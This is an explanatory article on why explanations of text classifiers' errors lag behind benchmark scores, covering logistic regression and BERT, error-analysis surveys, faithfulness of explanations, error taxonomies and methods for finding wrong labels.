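# Explaining the errors of text classifiers: why it lags behind benchmark scores, and the methods available

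## What a classifier's score shows and what an explanation of an error adds

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. For example, spam filters sort email into spam and not-spam, and sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative. Researchers usually judge a classifier by a benchmark score, a single figure for its performance on a fixed set of test texts. The most familiar benchmark score is accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label. A classifier with 92% accuracy mislabels 8 of every 100 texts, but the score doesn't show which ones or why.

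Each of those 8 is a misclassification, meaning that the classifier's label differs from the reference label. The reference label normally comes from a human annotator and is sometimes itself wrong. Explaining misclassifications takes different methods from counting them, and most methods for explaining them depend on how a classifier gets from a text to a label.

### From a text to a label

Nearly all classifiers work the same way. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the tokens to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the program outputs the most probable label.

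The simplest text classifiers use word counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook appendix *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe the text as a "bag of words" because the model keeps the number of times each word occurs and ignores the order. One standard model of this kind is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. Each word has a weight, positive if the word is evidence for the label and negative if it is evidence against. The model multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. With two labels, the model needs only one such sum, the logit z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z into a probability between 0 and 1, and the model assigns the label if the probability is above 0.5.

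A toy sentiment model, invented for illustration, has a bias of +0.2. Its word weights are +0.2 for "film", −0.6 for "not", −1.8 for "bad", +1.6 for "good" and 0 for all other words. For "The film was not bad", the logit is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 1.8 = −2.0, so the probability of "positive" is 0.12, and the model labels a mildly favourable remark as negative. Comparing this sentence with three similar ones helps to show what went wrong.

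| Sentence | Logit | P(positive) | Toy model's label | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | +2.0 | 0.88 | positive | positive |
| The film was bad | −1.4 | 0.20 | negative | negative |
| The film was not good | +1.4 | 0.80 | positive | negative |
| The film was not bad | −2.0 | 0.12 | negative | positive |

No choice of weights would let this model classify all four sentences correctly. Adding "not" has to raise the logit from below zero to above it in the "bad" sentences and lower it in the "good" ones, but "not" has a single weight, which can't be both positive and negative. An old remedy, which Jurafsky and Martin say works quite well in practice, is to attach the prefix NOT_ to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark. "Bad" after "not" then becomes NOT_bad, a separate word with its own weight.

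The weights come from training on labelled texts. After each text, training changes every weight by −η(p − y)x, where p is the model's probability that the text is positive, y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, x is the word's count in the text, and η is a small step size. So a negative review that contains "not" lowers the weight of "not", and a positive one raises it. If "not" appears mostly in negative reviews, its weight will tend to end up below zero, which is one way the toy model could have got its −0.6.

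With three or more labels, each label has its own weights and logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities sum to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with six logits, the largest is 3.2 and the next largest is 1.2, and the top label gets a probability of 0.74.

Neural networks keep this last step and replace what comes before it. The usual reference point is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google first trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. It has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and puts a special classification token in front of every text. In the smaller version, twelve layers of computation turn each token into a list of 768 numbers, which at every layer depend on all the other tokens, so the representation of "bad" can differ depending on whether "not"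 comes before it. To build a classifier, a developer adds one layer that converts the 768 numbers at the classification token into a logit per label, then fine-tunes the whole network by continuing to train all its parameters on labelled texts. For two labels, the new layer has 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million in the rest of the network.

Explanation is harder for BERT than for the toy model. Anyone can see how the word "bad" affects the toy model's output by reading its list of weights, and Jurafsky and Martin recommend looking at weights for that purpose. BERT has no fixed weight for "bad", and the word's effect depends on the rest of the text.

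A large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict the next token of a text, can classify without any training on the task. The user writes a prompt that lists the labels and asks for one of them. One prompt in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) describes the model as an expert analyst of film reviews, names five sentiment classes and asks for an answer without reasoning. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaces the classifiers from 24 earlier papers with a prompted model and copies the label definitions word for word into the question. An LLM also produces logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the logits of two candidate answers at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

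Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, points out that fine-tuned models expose their logits, while the paid interfaces to commercial LLMs typically return only a label, or some substitute for a probability that differs between providers. Unlike BERT, an LLM can also fail to give any label. *NEPSEE* (2026), a test of sentiment classification in Nepali, counted "don't know" and missing answers as errors; these made up between 0.6% and 3.3% of test sentences, depending on the LLM.

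Fine-tuned models and prompted LLMs are both still in use. On the Nepali sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but its lead over a fine-tuned model was not statistically significant. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) found that prompted LLMs often matched or beat fine-tuned models, but judged fine-tuned models more practical for labelling text in bulk. Methods for explaining errors therefore have to cover both kinds of model, and a method that needs logits or access to the model's internals will not work on every LLM.

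### What the score leaves open

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the classifier's labels with the reference labels. If "positive" is the class of interest, a false positive is a negative text that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is a positive text that it labels negative. The toy model produces a false positive on "The film was not good" and a false negative on "The film was not bad".

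The confusion matrix matters most when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. Researchers therefore often report precision, the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the truly positive texts that it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

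These measures separate kinds of error by label. They do not separate them by anything in the text. Take an invented test set of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, on which a classifier makes 80 errors: 40 false positives and 40 false negatives. Accuracy, precision and recall all come to 92%. Suppose that 100 of the reviews contain a negated sentence. The 80 errors could then fall in either of these ways, among others:

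| Pattern of errors | Errors in 100 negated texts | Errors in 900 other texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 8 (8%) | 72 (8%) | 92% |
| Concentrated | 60 (60%) | 20 (2.2%) | 92% |

The classifiers in the two rows can have identical confusion matrices but behave very differently in practice. The concentrated one does worse than a coin toss on negated texts, and fixing that weakness could remove three quarters of its errors. If half the texts in a new collection contained negation and the error rates for negated and other texts stayed the same, its accuracy would drop to about 69%, while the scattered one would stay at 92%.

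*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares two models fine-tuned on SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews. BERT scored 92.7% on the benchmark, and RoBERTa, a close relative, scored 94.8%. Both were also tested on simple sentences in which a negation at the end cancels a negative expectation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT failed on 84.8% of these and RoBERTa on 7.2%. The models were about two points apart on the benchmark but nearly 78 points apart on this construction. The test sentences came from templates about air travel, so the failure rates show how the models handle the construction, but not how many of their SST-2 errors it accounts for.

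Equal scores also don't show whether two classifiers make the same errors. In the comparison by Valdes Gonzalez, BERT reached 94.49% accuracy on SST-2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a few worked examples in its prompt, reached 94.45%. Each misclassified roughly 560 of the 10,103 test sentences, but these could be largely the same sentences or hardly overlap.

Real errors probably fall between the two rows of the table. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, collected 836 sentences that four classifiers all got wrong. Negation figured in 97 of them, a sizeable group but far from a majority. Newer models still have difficulty with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated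 its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. These percentages are for question answering and don't carry over to sentiment, but a fault with negation is still a realistic example.

### Four questions about an error

"Why did the classifier get this wrong?" can mean quite different things, and a method that answers one version of the question may be useless for another. The answers in the middle column are for the toy model and an imagined history of its training.

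| Question | Answer in the toy case | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts fail? | "The film was not bad" and others like it | Comparing outputs with reference labels; measuring error rates on chosen groups of texts |
| What do the failing texts have in common? | A negated word of praise or blame | Sorting errors into types; searching for groups with high error rates and describing them |
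| What in the model produced the error? | −1.8 for "bad" and −0.6 for "not", with no means of combining them | Attributions; counterfactual edits; study of internal features |
| What in the training data led to it? | "Not" occurred mainly in negative reviews | Tracing a prediction back to training texts |

An attribution is a number for each word that shows how far that word pushed the model towards or away from a label. A counterfactual edit is a small change to the text, made to see whether the prediction changes.

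Looking for what failing texts have in common can reveal systematic errors. In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022) contrast these with errors from noise in the data, which they regard as fairly harmless. Their toy example is a model that answers questions about pictures. It fails on "How many ducks are in the picture?" and "How many roosters are in the puddle?", but succeeds on "Do you see ducks in the puddle?". The combination of "how" and "many" is associated with failure, which suggests that the model has trouble counting. "Ducks" is just as frequent among the errors, but it is also frequent among the successes, so it doesn't explain the errors. Similarly, someone who reads only the errors of a film-review classifier may notice that most of them mention a film, but so do most of the reviews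 it classifies correctly.

Systematic errors often come from a shortcut, a surface feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) calls such patterns annotation artifacts and describes how they let a model score well with simple rules of thumb, without learning the task. The best-known cases come from datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. In the toy model, "not" is a shortcut because it pushes the prediction toward negative whatever it negates. Test sets tend to share the training data's patterns, so a shortcut gives the right label on most test texts, and a high score is no evidence that the model isn't using one.

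If a classifier's score drops when keywords are deleted, that suggests it uses them as a shortcut but doesn't prove it, because deletion also damages the text. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of social media posts, a fine-tuned BERT's score fell from 0.824 to 0.694 when the researchers deleted keywords. Some of that drop may come from the damage, since another fine-tuned model in the study got worse on every class, including those unrelated to the keywords.

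Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction. For example, the word "bad" contributed −1.8 in "The film was not bad". A global explanation covers behaviour across many texts, such as the classifier mislabelling 60% of negated reviews. In the toy model, a local explanation generalises easily because "bad" contributes −1.8 wherever it occurs. With BERT or an LLM, an explanation of one error may not hold for the next, even if the two sentences look alike.

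*Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is whether people find it convincing, from its faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what the model computed. Most people who saw the toy model call "The film was not bad" negative would say that it had ignored the "not". That explanation is plausible but false, because the model gave "not" a weight of −0.6, which lowered the logit from −1.4 to −2.0 and made the error worse. Similarly, in the LLM experiments in *How Language Models Process Negation*, accuracy dropped on negated prompts although the models' internal computations did respond to the negation.

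Choosing the right repair depends on explaining the error correctly. A developer who believed that the model ignored "not" might try to give the word more influence, but making its negative weight larger would push "not bad" even further from the correct label. In the toy model, the developer can catch the mistake by checking five numbers. Neural classifiers have no such list to check an explanation against, and Schlegel and colleagues describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

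## Why explanations of errors have received less attention than scores

Nearly every paper about a language-processing system reports a score, but far fewer report what kinds of mistakes the system makes. The best evidence for this gap comes from counts of conference papers in natural language generation (NLG), a neighbouring field whose systems write texts, such as match reports or summaries, instead of labelling them.

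### How many papers analyse errors

Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues set out to catalogue the errors of natural language generation (NLG) systems using papers from the field's conferences, but so few papers described any errors that they wrote *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) instead. They define an error as a countable instance of something that went wrong in the output text, judged against the input data, an outside source or the purpose of the text. An error analysis involves finding such errors, sorting them into categories and reporting how common each category is, so showing a few bad outputs doesn't qualify.

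The team reviewed all 111 papers from three conferences in 2010, 2015 and 2020, and kept the 71 that presented a text-producing system as a main contribution. Five of the 71 contained an error analysis. More than half didn't mention any error in the output, and most of the mentions in the rest were superficial. Error analyses appeared in 0 of 16 papers in 2010, 1 of 20 in 2015 and 4 of 35 in 2020, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend, because if the four analyses from 2020 were assigned at random among the 51 papers of 2010 and 2020, all four would land in 2020 about one time in five.

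*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann et al., 2022) applied a looser test to 66 NLG papers from 2021. Fifteen of them passed by analysing errors or merely demonstrating some failures, however briefly.

Nobody seems to have counted how many text classification papers include an error analysis. The closest figure comes from clinical concept extraction, in which a program finds mentions of conditions or events, such as delirium or falls, in patient records. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Advancing Systematic Error Analysis*, read 110 papers published between 2020 and 2023 and found that 30 described an error analysis. This is only a rough indication of how common error analysis is, because they were collecting error categories to test their own scheme. Some of the analyses also gave little detail. Of the 129 error categories in those 30 papers, nine were just "false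 positive" or "false negative", which any confusion matrix already shows.

| Counted by | Papers | What qualified | Number that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Miltenburg and colleagues | 71 on NLG systems, from 2010, 2015 and 2020 | Errors found, sorted and counted | 5 (7%) |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | 66 on NLG, from 2021 | An error analysis or a demonstration of failures | 15 (23%) |
| Fu and colleagues | 110 on clinical texts, from 2020–2023 | A description of an error analysis | 30 (27%) |

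Even reviews of reporting quality can leave out error analysis. In *The reporting quality of natural language processing studies*, Davidson, Poon and colleagues (2021) graded 164 studies of programs that process radiology reports, many of them classifiers. Their 15 criteria include precision, recall and the availability of code, but not error analysis.

The NLG figures may not apply to classification, where error analysis should be easier. Analysts of generated text have to read it closely to find the errors. With a classifier, they can list the errors immediately by comparing the output with the reference labels, and then only have to sort them.

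Some recent classification studies do that sorting thoroughly. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (2026), a clinician examined every false positive and false negative of the best LLM on hospital discharge summaries. The error categories included past drug use mistaken for current use, confusion between prescribed and illicit drugs, and faulty reference labels. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (2026) reviewed all the misclassified notes of its best and worst models in one group of patients and sorted the errors into four categories chosen in advance, one of them for cases where the model was right and the cancer registry wrong. However, the clinician in the drug-use study had also written the reference labels, whereas van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend annotators independent of the authors. Two good examples also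 don't show that practice has changed in general, and medical researchers may be stricter about errors than others.

### What researchers say holds them back

The NLG group next surveyed researchers about why they don't analyse errors more often, in *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* (2023). It recruited 72 respondents through mailing lists and social media. Of those who gave an affiliation, 51 worked in academia and 8 in industry. Most questions got far fewer than 72 answers. Only 37 people said whether they had ever carried out an error analysis, and 25 of them had.

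Of 31 respondents, 29 wanted to see more error analysis in the literature, but they were less keen on doing it themselves. Seventeen of 30 called it enjoyable, the same number called it boring or tedious, and nine agreed with both descriptions.

In the questionnaire, respondents said whether each of nine changes would make them more likely to include an error analysis in a paper. Each change received 32 answers, except the one to page limits, which received 31.

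| Change | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| More time | 26 | 4 |
| More money | 24 | 5 |
| More attention from reviewers to error analyses | 24 | 2 |
| An existing set of error categories | 23 | 3 |
| More collaborators | 22 | 3 |
| Dedicated annotation tools | 20 | 5 |
| An available pool of annotators | 20 | 6 |
| A template for crowdsourcing the work | 19 | 5 |
| A higher page limit | 16 | 6 |

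Van Miltenburg and colleagues, who advocate error analysis themselves, acknowledge that people who care about it were probably more likely to answer. They claim only that these barriers hold back at least some researchers. The answers are also people's predictions of their own behaviour, and it is easy to say that one would do more with more time.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues would rather reward error analyses than require them. They cite the COLING 2018 conference, whose organisers asked about error analysis on the review form and gave a prize for the best one. Conferences could also allow extra space for it, as many already do for sections on limitations and ethics. In shared tasks, where several teams build systems for the same problem, each team could sort some of the errors from all the systems into agreed categories, without knowing which system made them. The one rule they suggest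 is that a paper should include an error analysis if it presents a finished system and evaluates it both automatically and with human judges. For researchers with little time, they recommend a small but systematic analysis rather than a few hand-picked examples.

### Cheap scores and costly explanations

Once a labelled test set exists, scoring another classifier on it takes no human work, and anyone can repeat the test. Schlegel and colleagues attribute the popularity of benchmarks to this. But sorting errors has to start again with each new model. Fu's team needed two rounds of manual review over eight months to sort 2,804 errors. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *MedError* that sorting errors in clinical concept extraction was still typically manual and required people who understood both medicine and language processing. They tried six LLMs as assistants, but none came close to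 matching the human experts' sorting.

Researchers also report scores out of habit. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated an NLG system, and 98 of them used automatic metrics. In about 77% of cases, the papers gave no reason for choosing the metric. Comparability can't fully explain the use of scores here. The most common metric, BLEU, measures word overlap with a reference text and exists in incompatible versions, yet more than 60% of the papers that used it gave no details of their implementation. Accuracy has a single formula, so comparability is a better argument for scores in classification than in NLG.

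The cost of human work explains only part of the gap. Of the 66 papers that Gehrmann and colleagues examined, 48 included a human evaluation, more than three times the number that analysed errors or showed failures. Most of the research teams had therefore already found people to judge their systems' outputs, and could have asked them to mark and sort errors too, though this would have cost more. Page limits look like a minor reason, since raising them was the least popular of the nine changes in the survey.

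### No agreed answer to check against

A classifier's output can be compared with a reference label, but there is usually no reference explanation for an error. Even the type of error can be ambiguous. Van Miltenburg and colleagues imagine a match report that credits player A with two points, when A scored one and B scored two. Either the number or the player could be called the error, because correcting either one makes the sentence true.

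Written definitions reduce disagreement about how to categorize errors but don't eliminate it. While Fu and colleagues were developing their categories, two specialists, each with more than eight years' experience, independently sorted the same errors. Their agreement in two rounds was 0.71 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most often about whether a phrase should have been excluded and whether the human annotators had missed something.

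The cause of an error is even harder to establish than its type. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that the output alone can't reliably show how an error came about, so they exclude causes from their definition of error analysis. Error analysis in their sense can show what the failing texts have in common, but not what in the model or its training data made them fail. The counts above therefore cover only the simplest kind of explanation, and papers that trace their errors to a cause are probably rarer.

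Schlegel and colleagues found little consensus on how to judge an explanation's quality. This affects which method authors choose and makes it hard for them to prove to a reviewer that an explanation is right. A shared set of error categories would help, and 23 of the 32 survey respondents said that having one would make them more likely to analyse errors. But one respondent preferred to base categories on the errors that occur rather than force the errors into an existing scheme. Categories made for one dataset are likely to fit its errors better but be harder to compare with those used in other studies.

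### What reviewers and leaderboards reward

Authors have little reason to spend weeks on an error analysis if conferences accept papers without one. Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that evaluation will improve only if reviewers insist on it, and the survey respondents largely agreed. However, there is little direct evidence on whether pressure from reviewers works. In 2023, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no study on whether review forms change what authors submit.

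Leaderboards, public rankings of models by benchmark score, add another incentive. Schlegel and colleagues argue that a high position brings visibility, so researchers optimise whatever the benchmark measures, usually accuracy rather than the ability to explain. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that rankings hide models' weaknesses. They grant that the top model is easy to pick, but its position only means that it does best on most of the test examples. Test sets often differ from the texts a system handles in use, and failures on rare classes barely affect the total.

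They would replace the single number with an evaluation report that breaks results down by type of input, lists the kinds of error, and states how much quality is expected to drop when, for example, the news turns to an unfamiliar subject. Of their 66 papers, only 13 reported separate results for subgroups of the data. This is good evidence that authors rarely look beyond the overall score, but it doesn't show that leaderboards are the reason. Authors who never submit to a leaderboard may report a single score because it takes less work.

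Companies can build classifiers without having to please reviewers, so industry practice partly tests whether peer review explains the neglect of error analysis. One survey respondent described error analysis as unnecessary for academic publishing but standard procedure in industry. However, Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues report that practitioners often skip or rush it because the process is informal and cumbersome. If they are right, changing the review forms won't be enough to make error analysis routine.

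### Are there too few errors, or too many closed models?

Modern classifiers can make too few errors to be worth studying when the test set is small. At 98% accuracy, a classifier makes only ten errors on 500 texts, which is too few to reveal much of a pattern. On 10,000 texts, however, it makes 200, which is plenty to sort by hand.

Errors also come back when the texts change. Fu and colleagues describe a BERT classifier that detects falls in medical notes. It had an F1 score of 0.97 at the Mayo Clinic, where it was developed, but 0.82 and 0.21 on notes from two other health systems. Across this classifier and a program that detects delirium, 58% of the 2,804 apparent errors came from labels that human annotators had missed. A developer who saw only the scores might have spent months repairing the model, even though many of the faults were in the reference labels.

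Closed models are an obstacle to some methods. The companies behind many strong LLMs don't release the models' parameters, so outsiders can't study the internal computation that led to an error. They can still sort a closed model's errors, because this requires only the texts, the reference labels and the model's outputs. Error analyses were also scarce in the NLG papers of 2010 and 2015, before commercial LLMs existed, so closed models don't explain the earlier scarcity.

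Authors create a more basic obstacle when they don't release their system's outputs. Only two of the papers that Gehrmann and colleagues examined came with outputs on the test set. Without these, other researchers can't analyse the errors unless they run the system again, and a commercial model may have changed or disappeared by then.

### A large field that seldom looks at errors

Language researchers do pay attention to explanation in general. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the subject areas they compared. Researchers in other areas often cite such papers. Of 138 survey respondents, most of whom worked on something else, 133 considered interpretability and analysis work important.

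The practical effect of interpretability research is less clear. Respondents generally thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than the others did. A common complaint was that the findings give no guidance on what to do next. Mosbach and colleagues also found that many new methods draw heavily on interpretability findings, but that the most influential papers from other areas tend to cite them without depending on them.

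The shortage therefore seems to be more in applying explanation methods to errors than in inventing them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has counted how many of the 160 papers explain misclassifications, and the 160 include any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language models, such as studies of how models change during training. But plenty of methods are clearly available, and the counts above suggest that most authors don't take even the simplest step of sorting the errors. Advice to researchers can also leave out interpretability methods. Gehrmann and colleagues omitted them from their recommendations because evaluation doesn't strictly require them, although they note that such methods can uncover shortcuts and systematic errors.

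Scores deserve much of the attention they get. Schlegel and colleagues criticize current benchmarks but credit shared, repeatable tests with driving progress in text classification. Separate research groups can use a common score to compare their models, while a detailed account of one model's errors can't establish that another model is better. Even someone who works entirely on errors needs scores, because the obvious way to check whether a repair worked is to measure the error rate again, on the affected texts and on all the others.

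### Giving explanations a score of their own

If researchers work on what benchmarks measure, one remedy is to have benchmarks measure explanations. Schlegel and colleagues proposed this for text classification in 2022. In the short term, the people who label the test texts would also mark the words that justify each label, called a rationale. Annotators already have to find a reason to choose a label, so Schlegel and colleagues expect the extra effort to be small. A classifier would then have to produce both a label and a rationale. A program would score the rationale by its overlap with the human one, so the test would be automatic and repeatable, like measuring accuracy.

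Overlap is a poor measure of whether an explanation is faithful, however, as Schlegel and colleagues recognise. A classifier can score well by pointing to the words a person would choose, whether or not those words affected its decision. Misclassifications add another problem, because the human rationale justifies the reference label and the classifier has chosen a different one. In the toy model's error on "The film was not bad", an annotator would probably mark "not bad" as the reason for "positive". The toy model's two strongest pieces of evidence for "negative" are also "not" and "bad". The overlap would be perfect, but the score wouldn't show that the model can't combine the two words.

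Other automatic measures test faithfulness more directly. Sufficiency measures whether the classifier makes nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone as from the full text, and comprehensiveness measures whether the rationale includes all the words that matter. But Schlegel and colleagues cite findings that both can keep fluctuating after a model's accuracy has settled. They also cite findings that human rationales don't always score well on these measures, so a benchmark built on them could penalise a classifier for giving the same reasons as a person.

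In the longer term, Schlegel and colleagues want to measure whether explanations are useful to people. Experiments with human participants would be the best test, but researchers would have to repeat them for each new method, at a cost that a benchmark is supposed to avoid. They suggest three cheaper substitutes:

- a game in which people look for texts that the system explains badly, so that the test set keeps getting harder;
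- a model trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an explanation;
- reactions on social media, such as whether an explanation posted under a misleading claim reduces how far the claim spreads.

A trained judge may itself learn shortcuts. A wrong explanation posted in public could do harm, and a popular explanation may not be faithful.

The proposal had not led to an agreed standard by 2024. Researchers surveyed that year by Mosbach and colleagues still said that interpretability research lacked standardised, robust methods and needed more human-centred work. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reported that clinical concept extraction had no standard framework even for sorting errors into types, which is a more modest goal than scoring explanations of their causes.

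## Sorting errors into types, by hand and with language models

The simplest way to study a classifier's errors is to read the misclassified texts. An analyst takes a sample, looks for recurring problems and drafts a list of categories. Several people then assign a category to each text in a new sample, without seeing one another's answers. The analyst measures how well they agree and counts the texts in each category. The categories are usually specific to the study. *A survey of recent error annotation schemes for automatically generated text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2022) found little agreement on how many types of error to distinguish or how finely to divide them.

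### The errors that every classifier made

De Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) give a detailed example for text classification in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*. They fine-tuned BERT on each of three datasets of reviews labelled positive or negative: one of Amazon products and two of films, PangMovie and VaderMovie. They then fed the 768 numbers that BERT produces for each text to four other classifiers, including logistic regression. BERT and the other four had similar scores. The team studied only the texts that all five got wrong: 216 from Amazon, 120 from PangMovie and 85 from VaderMovie.

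These texts may not be the hardest for every model. The five classifiers all used the same BERT representations, so all of them could misclassify a text that BERT represents badly. RoBERTa and BART had similar scores, but the team left the question of whether such models make the same types of error to future work.

The team drafted the categories on one small batch of texts, refined them on another, and then drew 60 new texts from each dataset. Eight volunteers, four from computer science and four from linguistics, judged 90 texts each, so every text had four judges. They saw the text, the reference label and the model's label, said whether the model or the human had misclassified the text, and then chose a reason from this list or "none of the above".

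| Reason | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Irony, humour or figurative language | "Final verdict: you've seen it all before." |
| Ambivalence | Praise and criticism, with neither predominant | "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap" |
| Lack of textual cues | Too little in the text to decide | "Big biggg large shoes as expected and loose fitting" |
| Incorrect prediction despite cues | The text is clear enough, but the model gets it wrong | "A film of precious increments artfully camouflaged as everyday activities" |
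| Incorrect label | The reference label is wrong | "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months", labelled positive |

The judges blamed the model for half of the errors in Amazon, 65% in PangMovie and almost 80% in VaderMovie. They blamed the human label for 33%, 17% and 7%, respectively, and left the rest undecided. Ambivalence was the most common reason for errors in product reviews, at 30%. Sarcasm was almost absent in product reviews but accounted for more than 23% of the errors in film reviews.

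Between a quarter and a little over a third of the errors, depending on the dataset, fell under "incorrect prediction despite cues", which gives little information about what went wrong, so the judges sorted those 52 texts again using ten linguistic categories, such as negation, idiom, comparison and world knowledge. Comparisons and contrasts made up 55% of the Amazon errors in this round, and missing world knowledge made up a third of those in VaderMovie. But the round included only 14 Amazon texts and 22 from VaderMovie, so a few reviews could change these percentages considerably.

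### How much agreement is enough?

De Andrade and colleagues report consensus on the reason for about 81% of the texts and conclude that their categories work. However, their definition of consensus is lenient, since two votes out of four were enough if the other two judges disagreed with each other. Four people choosing at random among six options would reach consensus 65% of the time. With the three options of the first question (model, human or "I don't know"), they would reach it 78% of the time, compared with at least 87% for the real judges. Better evidence of agreement is that all four judges gave the same answer to the first question on 33 of the 60 Amazon texts, whereas random choices would produce about two such cases.

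Researchers usually correct for chance agreement with a statistic such as kappa, which is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The correction can be large. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers whether texts were factually consistent with their sources. The workers agreed 60.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.07.

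### When the label is the error

The rope review counts as a misclassification because of a fault in its label, so studying the model can't explain the error. The review is a complaint, and the classifier correctly called it negative. The Amazon labels come from customers' star ratings, with four or five stars counted as positive. This customer may have clicked the wrong star, or may have liked the rope for reasons the review doesn't mention.

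Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, separate several problems with labels. A label is incorrect if the text has one true label and the dataset gives another. For example, CoNLL-2003, a dataset of names in news articles, labels the city of Durban as a person. A text is ambiguous if at least two labels are valid. Labels are inconsistent if annotators resolve the same ambiguity differently in similar cases, as when CoNLL-2003 treats "Wimbledon" as a location in an article but not in its headline. Sometimes no available label fits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a hand check of 400,000 scanned documents that took about two years, recorded documents that fit no category separately from those that belonged in a different one.

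Even a few wrong labels can account for many apparent errors. Their share grows as classifiers improve, so the remaining errors reveal less about the classifier. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reviews have the wrong label, and that a two-label classifier judges 95% of reviews correctly, whether or not their labels are right. The benchmark will count about 77 errors, 37% of them due to wrong labels. If a better classifier judges 99% correctly, the benchmark will count about 39 errors, 75% of them due to wrong labels.

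Choosing texts that every classifier gets wrong makes this worse. Guo (2026) measured the effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that two groups of researchers have relabelled. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Text classifiers may behave differently, but the same logic applies. The judges' 33% for Amazon is therefore not an estimate of the share of all Amazon labels that are wrong.

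### Finding wrong labels

Checking every label is expensive, so researchers usually use models to find the labels that are likely to be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning. They calculated each text's label probabilities with a classifier that hadn't been trained on that text. From these probabilities they estimated how many labels were wrong, and flagged that many texts, starting with those where another label was much more probable than the given one. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged text, except in the largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, 725 of the 1,310 flagged labels were wrong by this test.

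LLMs can flag possible label errors without being trained on the dataset. Nahum and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four LLMs, each with four prompts. Two of them relabelled every text for which the LLMs' label differed from the reference label, without seeing either label. When the LLMs were more than 95% confident in a different label, the reference label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

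Another method uses the pattern of answers across many models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adapted it from educational testing. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a question that is merely hard. If the reference answer is wrong, strong models should match it less often than weak ones. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the reference is

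P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and c and d are its values at very low and very high ability. Land and Bikel fitted the curve twice for each question, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged questions for which d = 0 fitted better. With answers from 114 models, 95% of the top 200 flagged questions had wrong reference answers. GPT-5.4, summarising the opinions of several strong models, made that judgement, so the 95% doesn't come from human checking.

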